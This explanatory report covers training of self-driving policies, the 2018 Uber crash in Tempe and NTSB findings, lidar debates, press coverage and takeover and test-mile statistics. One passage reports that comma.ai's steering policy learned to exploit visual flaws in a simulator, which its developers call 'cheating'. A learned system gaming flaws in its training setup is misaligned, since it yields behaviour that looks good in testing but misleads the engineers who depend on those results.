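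The truck-software company PlusAI (2026) also trains its planner by self-play, but a separate safety layer checks the proposed paths for collisions before the truck follows one. This resembles Mobileye's division between a learned policy and hard constraints. The safety layer would help prevent the truck from following an unsafe path, but it probably wouldn't prevent it from stopping to give way when nobody expects it.

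### From the simulator to the road

A policy that drives well in a simulator faces two further problems in a real vehicle. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addressed both with a full-size Ford van. The simulator gave the policy a complete and exact top-down map of the scene, but the van had to reconstruct that map from a front camera, with errors and blind spots. The van also responded to the same steering command differently from the simulated car because of its wheelbase, tyres and control delays. The researchers wrote software to convert the camera image into the simulator's format and the policy's outputs into physical commands. After about 30 minutes of calibration and no training on real roads, the van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and handled a stop sign. The researchers call this a proof of concept. Even moving between simulators can be hard. The Tartu policies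 made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training randomly varied the strength of their steering and acceleration by up to 10%.

Another approach is to train a driver on exact information, then train a camera-based network to copy that driver. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, does this without using human paths as training targets. Its policy scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. Xiaomi uses self-play in the version it deploys on real roads, although self-play brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark. The company's explanation is that the other cars in nuPlan follow a simple formula, so the benchmark doesn't reward natural interaction. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to interaction, the skill that matters most in traffic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds a step that retrains only the vision part of the network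 on matched pairs of simulated and real images.

The largest set of road results comes from comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a steering policy inside a world model, a network that generates the video a car would record if it moved in a given way. They trained the world model on 400,000 one-minute recordings. Together, these are nearly 9,000 times as long as the Interstate 80 video, although that video showed many cars at once.

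The company had also tried a simpler simulator, which shifted recorded images to show the road from a slightly different position. The shifting left visual flaws that grew with the distance from the human driver's path. The policy learned to steer using these flaws, which real cameras don't produce. Goff and colleagues call this "cheating". They added noise that limited the vision network's output to about 700 bits of information, so that it could carry less of this detail.

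| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Average error on recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying recordings | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

As with Wayve and Waymo, the policy that matched recordings most closely drove the worst. The company then released both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. On 40,026 trips with the world-model policy, drivers had the system switched on for 29.92% of the time and 52.49% of the distance, compared with 27.63% and 48.10% for the shifted-image policy. These results are good evidence that such training can produce steering people are willing to use, but weak evidence about safety, because they don't count corrections or crashes, the drivers had to supervise, and a conventional radar-based system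 controlled the speed.

### World models that leave out the crash

When Goff and colleagues had their world model simulate a car drifting half a metre sideways, the generated video showed a smaller drift. A similar bias towards normal driving could be much more dangerous just before a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two leading models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in real collisions. Each model received an image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the other videos, the car left its given path, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or that vehicle turned away or vanished.

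The models had learned from driving in which dangerous moments almost always ended safely. A policy trained or checked with them could therefore score well for driving straight at a pedestrian. Henaff's penalty might not catch this, because copies of a model that have all learned from safe endings could agree in predicting another safe ending.

The obvious remedy is to include failures in the training data. Qu and colleagues let partly trained drivers make mistakes in a simulator while an expert policy labelled the correct actions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a paper from Wisconsin, instead used real accident videos, with 6,194 crash clips in the training set. Its model generated the collision in 86% of the same 100 scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

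They then recorded six trials in which a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a research van. At five moments in each trial after the dummy had started to cross, the models had to choose whether to brake or drive on. The new model chose to brake all 30 times, and Vista did so nine times. At 30 earlier moments, when braking was unnecessary, Vista always chose correctly, while the new model chose to brake too early three times. A person drove the van at low speed throughout, so neither model's choices have yet controlled a vehicle on the road.

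## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, the ride-hailing company, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules. Several of the worst faults in Tempe were in logic that engineers had designed, whereas the learned policies at Wayve, Waymo and New York University failed because of gaps in what they had learned.

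### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects, classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. The prediction depended on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that the software assigned to each class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the positions recorded before the change.

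Herzberg was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The car's log shows how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
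| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never predicted that she was crossing the road. When it kept a classification long enough to use some history, that history was very short. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it covered 0.3 seconds, in which a person walks about half a metre. So little sideways movement is weak evidence against an assumption that vehicles follow their lanes.

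The radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB's report suggests the same, but according to the report's more detailed description, the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere. If it consistently classified them as pedestrians, it could use their movement to predict that they would cross, but it never classified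 Herzberg as a pedestrian.

### A one-second delay and a disabled backup

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

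In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The car's braking was limited to 7 m/s² and could build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software registered the emergency. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, if it had started braking at once, within both limits, it would still have reached that point at 30 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have arrived at about 23 mph. The greater loss was the 4.4 seconds in which the software had detected an object but did not predict its path.

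The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

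Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some physical evidence by driving a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

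Early press coverage blurred the two braking systems. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking was disabled, following the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. This was true of Volvo's system, but Uber's could brake in an emergency after the delay if it calculated that it could avoid the crash. The final report also revised other details:

| | Preliminary report | Final report |
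| --- | --- | --- |
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
| Emergency registered | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Braking that counted as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s² |
| Alert to the safety driver | None by design | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Safety driver's personal phone | Not in use, by her own account | Streaming a television show |

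### What the crash means for rules and for learning

The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not explain how Uber built each component. The classifier was probably a trained network, as such components usually are, so its switching between vehicle, bicycle and other was probably a failure of learned perception. The logic that made this switching so dangerous was designed by engineers, not learned by trial and error. They chose to have the system ignore an object's history when its class changed, assign no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, delay braking, and not brake if braking would only make a crash less severe.

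Supporters of learning can cite the crash as a good example of a rule that people failed to write. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their safety drivers routinely met people crossing between junctions, and the company trained them to expect it. A path predictor trained on recordings of those encounters could have learned that people cross there, which the engineers had left out. It might still have failed with a person pushing a bicycle at night, which is much rarer.

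Supporters of rules can point out that investigators could match each wrong prediction to the design choice behind it, and that Uber could then change those choices. This matching would be much harder with a single end-to-end network. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's new software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and dropped the one-second delay. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. When Uber reran the crash data, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because the software contained other improvements, the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

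An explicit rule that is easy to fix after a death is still a weak safeguard if nobody notices the gap beforehand. Uber's engineers could have noticed this gap, since their colleagues were teaching safety drivers about it. The crash is stronger evidence for independent backup systems than for either explicit rules or trial and correction. Volvo's braking system did not rely on Uber's classifications, so it could have acted while Uber's software was still reclassifying the pedestrian.

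### Why the safety driver was not watching

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than half a kilometre. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but its log recorded no interaction at that time.

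The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The preliminary report had noted that the streetlights did not shine directly on that part of the road, but investigators who visited at night found the lighting sufficient. When police re-enacted the approach four days after the crash, the officer driving could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away.

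People are poor at watching automation because it gives them very little to do. Someone supervising a self-driving car may wait hours before having to act, without the constant feedback that steering and braking provide. Psychologists call the resulting decline in attention "automation complacency", and researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial work. People are also worse at noticing failures when the automation fails rarely, so improving the software can make its human supervisor less reliable. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that drivers "are poor at monitoring automation".

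The safety driver in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Complacency partly explains why she felt able to look away, though she also broke an explicit ban on using phones. By contrast, Wayve's 2018 car made mistakes so often that its safety driver could hardly stop paying attention.

### Uber's supervision and Arizona's oversight

Uber had a camera on the safety driver in every test car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the rule on phone use. They dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash before it happened. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

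Until the autumn of 2017, one person in each car watched the road while another recorded how the software behaved. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and cut the crew to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining person had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if they were using a phone. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

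The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It said Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor supervision and a lack of precautions against complacency. The other contributing factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine.

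An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, so naming her first is defensible, but it understates how much Uber's design depended on her. The company relied mainly on one person staying alert to protect against emergencies, despite decades of research showing that people do this badly. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable."

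Arizona let companies test without applying for permission. The state set up an oversight committee in 2015, but according to IEEE Spectrum it met only twice, and neither the committee nor two state departments collected any safety information from the companies. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

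Other states asked for more. California required a permit and specialised training for safety drivers. Pennsylvania's guidance, which the Tempe crash influenced, called for a second person or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph. The state's process was voluntary, but all six companies testing there went through it. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two people in each car, a maximum speed of 25 mph and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

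### Fewer lidar units and frequent takeovers

Within days of the crash, journalists reported two possible warning signs. Insurance Journal's *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents* (2018), a Reuters report, compared the Volvo with Uber's earlier Ford Fusion test cars:

| Sensors | Ford Fusion | Volvo XC90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar units | 7 | 1 |
| Radars | 7 | 10 |
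| Cameras | 20 | 7 |

The NTSB confirmed that the car had only one lidar but counted eight radars and eleven cameras. Velodyne, which made the lidar, acknowledged a blind zone of about three metres around the vehicle. The concern about low obstacles was reasonable, since a former employee told Reuters that in late 2016 a Volvo nearly hit the lowered tail lift of a delivery truck at 35 mph.

Radar detected Herzberg at 107 metres and lidar 0.4 seconds later, the software tracked her until the crash, and the log recorded no sensor faults, so the blind zone does not explain her death. At 39 mph, the car would also have crossed a three-metre blind zone in less than a fifth of a second. More lidar units might have helped the software classify her consistently, but the NTSB did not examine that possibility in its findings or name the reduction in lidar units as a cause.

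The second warning sign was how often drivers had to take over. Citing company documents, Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo had reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. Lee (2018) noted that Arizona did not require companies to disclose such figures. The two figures come from different states and may have been counted under different rules, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

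The NTSB did not name the takeover rate as a cause either. A high rate is evidence that the software was immature, but it can't be used to predict which fault will kill someone. The frequent interventions also did not keep the safety driver alert. On the night of the crash, the car took about 24 minutes to complete its 11.2-mile loop. At that pace, 13 miles takes about 28 minutes. Uber's software needed constant supervision, but that was long enough with nothing to do for her attention to lapse.

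*At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber had reduced some safety precautions while its cars were failing more often than its competitors'. The NTSB's findings support this broader criticism, particularly its findings that Uber had removed the second person from the car and disabled Volvo's braking.

### Testing and crash-reporting rules in 2026

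In 2019 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, to make every company that tests automated cars on public roads submit a safety assessment. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it kept safety drivers attentive. It wanted Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattention, and to have experts review the application before the state granted a permit.

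Federal policy has focused more on what happens after a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new reports from Tesla, one of them about a collision involving a remote operator. Such reports can reveal a pattern across many cars, but they cannot replace a review before testing, in which reviewers might have questioned Uber's one-person crews before anyone died.

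In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA plans to seek public comment on how to assess their safety, and expects to eventually identify driving skills that companies must demonstrate in repeatable tests. A test with a pedestrian crossing between junctions would have exposed the gap in Uber's software.

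The government is also loosening some requirements. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a June 2026 proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. Automatic emergency braking was not required in 2018, so Uber broke no federal standard by disabling Volvo's system. NHTSA has since adopted a requirement, but its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a move to give manufacturers more time to comply.

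Companies still rely on safety drivers to catch mistakes. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company testing automated cars in Texas, after 16 crashes that all happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes or merge without yielding.

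## How the press covered sensors and test miles from 2016 to 2019

From 2016, the press asked which sensors a self-driving car needs and how far it must drive before anyone can call it safe. Reporters returned to both questions when they counted the lidar units on Uber's test car and the miles it drove between human takeovers. Most of the articles got individual facts right but were weaker on what those facts could prove. They often failed to distinguish a car that had learned to recognise lorries from one that had learned to drive.

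### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records brightness and colour, and software has to infer distance from the picture. Radar sends out radio waves and times their reflections, and the change in their frequency gives the object's relative speed. Lidar times reflected laser pulses. If a pulse returns after time t, the distance to the object is

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has hit something 60 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional picture.

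| Sensor | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Reads signs, traffic lights and lane markings | Darkness, glare and bad weather; no direct measure of distance |
| Radar | Measures distance and speed, even in fog or darkness | Little detail about shape or height, so a stopped lorry can resemble an overhead sign |
| Lidar | Measures distance and shape precisely, even in darkness | Heavy rain, fog and snow; cannot read the colour of a traffic light; high cost in the 2010s |

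Lidar's main safety advantage is that software can detect an obstacle without recognising it. A cluster of reflections in the lane means something solid is there, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Fortune (2016) reported in October that Tesla's self-driving system would use cameras and radar but not lidar, which most other companies were using. Tesla had also stopped using the Mobileye vision chips and software found in its earlier cars. The two companies had argued publicly that summer about the safety of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *Elon Musk still doesn’t think LIDAR is necessary for fully driverless cars* (Hawkins, February 2018) reported that Tesla's chief executive considered lidar "a crutch".

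Tesla set out its argument more fully in April 2019. It argued that humans drive with their eyes, so images must contain enough information for driving, and that a driverless car has to understand images anyway. Geo Week News (2019) quotes Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that lidar "sidesteps" the problem of understanding images and "gives a false sense of progress". Musk had also predicted that lidar would lead companies to a "local maximum", a design that works well at first but that they cannot improve without starting again.

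Humans can drive by sight, but this does not show that images were enough for the software of 2019. The need to understand images is a good argument against relying on lidar alone, but companies such as Waymo used lidar together with cameras.

Jalopnik's *Why Elon Musk Shouldn't Dismiss Lidar UPDATED* argued for using lidar and cameras together, so that each could compensate when the other failed. It cited MIT researchers who had used pictures of bicycles on the back of a van to confuse camera systems. In later simulations by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, a painted wall similarly fooled the learned driver but not the radar. Jalopnik also suggested that Tesla had a commercial motive for dismissing lidar, since it wanted to make cars it had already sold autonomous through a software update, and none of them had lidar. But the article gave no figures for how often systems with or without lidar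 missed an obstacle. Jalopnik acknowledged in a correction that bad weather affects lidar too.

### The crashes at Williston and Mountain View

By then Tesla's choice of sensors had come up in coverage of fatal crashes. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla Model S hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was controlling the car's speed and steering when the lorry crossed its path. Neither Autopilot nor the driver, Joshua Brown, braked, and Brown was killed.

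TechYes' *Tesla autopilot fatal accident nhtsa investigation ends*, a copy of an article from The Verge, reported Tesla's explanation that its system had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. It also quoted Musk as saying that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking. The radar, the second sensor, provided little protection because engineers had designed the software to ignore some of its signals. Uber's one-second braking delay was also a response to false alarms.

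NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It explained that research had validated camera and radar braking systems for rear-end collisions, but not for collisions with crossing traffic. Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* reported this limitation accurately, but its headline suggested that the agency had cleared the software. The software had no defect in NHTSA's sense because it was not designed to stop reliably for a crossing lorry.

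The Verge article also repeated a finding that Tesla's crash rate fell by 40% after the company installed Autopilot. The finding compares crash rates before and after installation, not between miles driven with the system on and off, so it is weak evidence about Autopilot itself.

The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology, his hands were off the wheel for 37 of the 37.5 minutes he spent on Autopilot.

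On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane into the area between the motorway and an exit lane. A game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him.

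Hackaday covered the Tempe and Mountain View crashes together in April 2018 but distinguished between the two systems. Uber's car was supposed to plan routes and stop at red lights, whereas Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with lane-keeping. Hackaday argued that both crashes might have more to do with how people supervise automation than with the driving technology.

In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation, and said Tesla had not limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Software updates had not removed the danger described in NHTSA's 2017 report.

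Lidar would probably have detected both lorries and the barrier as solid objects, which supports Tesla's critics. But detection alone is not enough, because Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg with lidar and still failed to brake in time. At Mountain View, the car first made a steering error, and better obstacle detection could only have limited the consequences.

### Learned perception mistaken for learned driving

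Reporters often wrote about a car's "AI" as if one learned system both recognised objects and decided how to drive. In January 2017, Scientific American's *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"* described Tesla's "shadow mode", in which the car's computer compares its own driving decisions with the human driver's. It also said the cars share what they learn through "fleet learning", a company term that suggests they teach each other to drive.

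Shadow mode resembles an open-loop test, because the computer's decisions never affect what happens next. Tesla also did not replace its hand-written driving code with a single network until 2024. Before then, recordings from the fleet could help train a network to recognise a trailer without changing the hand-written rules for when to brake.

*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in early 2018, made a subtler version of this mistake. It quoted an NTSB staff member who said that the Williston data showed that the car had failed to detect the lorry, but not why. It then discussed how hard deep learning is to explain, with examples from image labelling and the game Go. But the NTSB's remark was about the data investigators had obtained, so it is not evidence that a learned driving policy could not be explained. The essay itself noted that Tesla's software was nothing like the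 program that taught itself Go.

Peters (2018), in *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another 'AI winter'*, quoted a Verge article that called self-driving cars "self-trained systems". That description did not fit much of the industry in 2018. nuTonomy used written rules to decide what its cars should do, and Waymo's learned planner was an experiment that temporarily replaced the usual planner in a test car. Ximalaya's *Road block*, the transcript of a magazine article, said that computers process data to extract "general rules about how driving works". That describes a policy trained by imitation, but not a car that combines a learned detector with a hand-written planner.

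The same Verge article discussed whether a self-driving car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if it had never seen one. The car has to detect the person, predict an unusual movement and respond safely. Lidar can help with detection even if the software has no category for pogo sticks. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, replied that many teams could handle this at a crosswalk, but that governments should also ask people to be "lawful and considerate". Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, objected that this shifted responsibility onto pedestrians, when companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets.

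Confusing the two kinds of learning could lead critics to blame machine learning for faults in hand-written logic, as in Tempe, and enthusiasts to assume wrongly that every recorded mile made a car better at driving.

Wayve's 2018 car had learned its driving decisions, but some reports focused more on its hardware. Futurism contrasted its single camera with the eight on a Tesla and suggested that the method could make detailed 3D maps obsolete. Futurism also said the car had learned to follow the road "indefinitely", although Wayve had tested it on 250 metres of private road. One camera was enough there because the car only had to follow a lane at low speed.

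Smart Cities Dive repeated Wayve's forecast that its system might become "super-human" within months. The article also suggested that distraction would be less of a problem at Wayve than at Uber because Wayve's method needs an engaged safety driver, but that requirement does not ensure that the driver stays attentive.

### California's takeover reports

California requires companies with a permit for testing self-driving cars to report their autonomous miles and their takeovers. TechYes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy of an article from The Verge, defines a takeover as a case where the technology fails or safe operation requires the driver to take control. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) called these self-reported figures the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United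 States.

Reporters divided the miles by the takeovers and ranked the companies. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* put Waymo first, with 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. BMW came second with a single takeover in only 638 miles. If takeovers occur at random, a 95% confidence interval for BMW's true average runs from about 115 to about 25,000 miles per takeover, so BMW could have been far better than Waymo or far worse than several companies ranked below it.

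More miles would narrow that range, but they would not make the ranking fair, because companies test on different roads. Suppose Company A needs a takeover every 8,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 800 miles in city centres, while Company B needs one every 10,000 miles in suburbs and every 1,000 in city centres. If A does 95% of its driving in suburbs and B does 80% of its driving in city centres, A reports about 5,500 miles per takeover and B about 1,200, even though B is better on both kinds of road.

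Companies also interpret the definition differently, and can disagree about whether to report takeovers made to avoid an imminent crash, to stop blocking traffic or out of caution. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called takeovers a "messy statistic" because teams report different things, but still concluded from the same figures that only Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, showed real capability.

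Publishing the takeover rate also gives companies a reason to discourage takeovers. A safety driver who waits to see whether the car will recover records fewer takeovers than one who acts early, and a driver who isn't watching records the fewest until something goes wrong. When a car learns from corrections, each avoided takeover also removes a training example. Companies that want good data need drivers to intervene whenever they have doubts, but those interventions lower the companies' rankings.

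Companies' views of the measure changed. Waymo (2019) publicised its improved rate of one takeover per 11,017 miles and said that the reports help the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". A year later, Claims Journal quoted Waymo as saying that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a "myth" that takeovers show whether a car is ready for commercial use, although Cruise's distance per takeover had just risen by 134%. Both criticisms were reasonable, but both companies had done well in the rankings and had other data they could have published.

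California still publishes the reports. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) counted more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The figures are still useful for spotting changes within one company if its test roads and the reporting rules stay the same.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In April 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving would be needed to demonstrate safety directly. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the failure rate per mile is

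F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸

The probability of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, a fleet as deadly as human drivers must have no more than a 5% chance of producing the same clean record:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. If anyone dies, they need more. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how many miles it would take to estimate a rate precisely, and to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers:

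| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

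Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock in its coverage of the report as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". That is true of deaths, but the table shows that a few million miles could be enough to draw conclusions about injuries or crashes if a fleet had none, though no real fleet was likely to manage that. At the time, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of covering that distance without a death.

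*Scientific American* reported the 275 million miles accurately and noted that Tesla owners had driven 130 million miles on Autopilot by the time of the Williston crash. But one death in 130 million miles is consistent with a true rate of about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so Autopilot could have been much safer or much more dangerous than average. The national death rate is also a poor comparison because drivers were supervising Autopilot and it was designed mainly for highways.

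Hackaday compared Uber's one death in about 3 million miles with a national average of one in more than 90 million. This is better evidence, since a fleet as safe as average drivers would have had only about a 3% chance of a death so soon. One death is too few to establish a precise rate, but it can count against a claim of safety after far fewer miles than a fleet would have to drive without a death to support one.

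Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagreed with RAND and concluded that a fleet typically needs only millions of miles to meet a "Vision Zero" standard for fatal crashes with 95% confidence. His figure for Sweden, where fatal crashes are rarer, was 1.9 billion miles. Under RAND's method, five million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above about 60 per 100 million miles, 55 times the human rate. Young's lower figure therefore depends on a different standard or different assumptions, and does not show that RAND's calculation was wrong.

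### Why new software reopens the question

RAND's formula assumes that the chance of a death stays the same for all 275 million miles, but companies keep changing their software. If 100 cars receive an update every month, they drive about 1.8 million miles on each version, less than 1% of the required distance.

When engineers change one rule in a rule-based system, they can often identify the situations the change affects and argue that earlier test miles still count for the rest. This argument can fail when rules interact, but it is much harder to make for a learned driving system, because retraining can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. The earlier miles are still some evidence about the company's methods and hardware, but engineers need to test how the system's behaviour has changed to know whether those miles apply to the retrained system. Few articles on test miles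 discussed such tests.

A large fleet reduces the problem for common crashes. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's driverless total at more than 220 million miles through March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June, so the fleet was covering roughly 4 million miles a week. In 4 million miles, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 15 injury crashes, while Waymo at its average rate would have about 3. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company could detect it within weeks. But at that weekly mileage, a single version would need about 16 months to drive RAND's 275 million miles.

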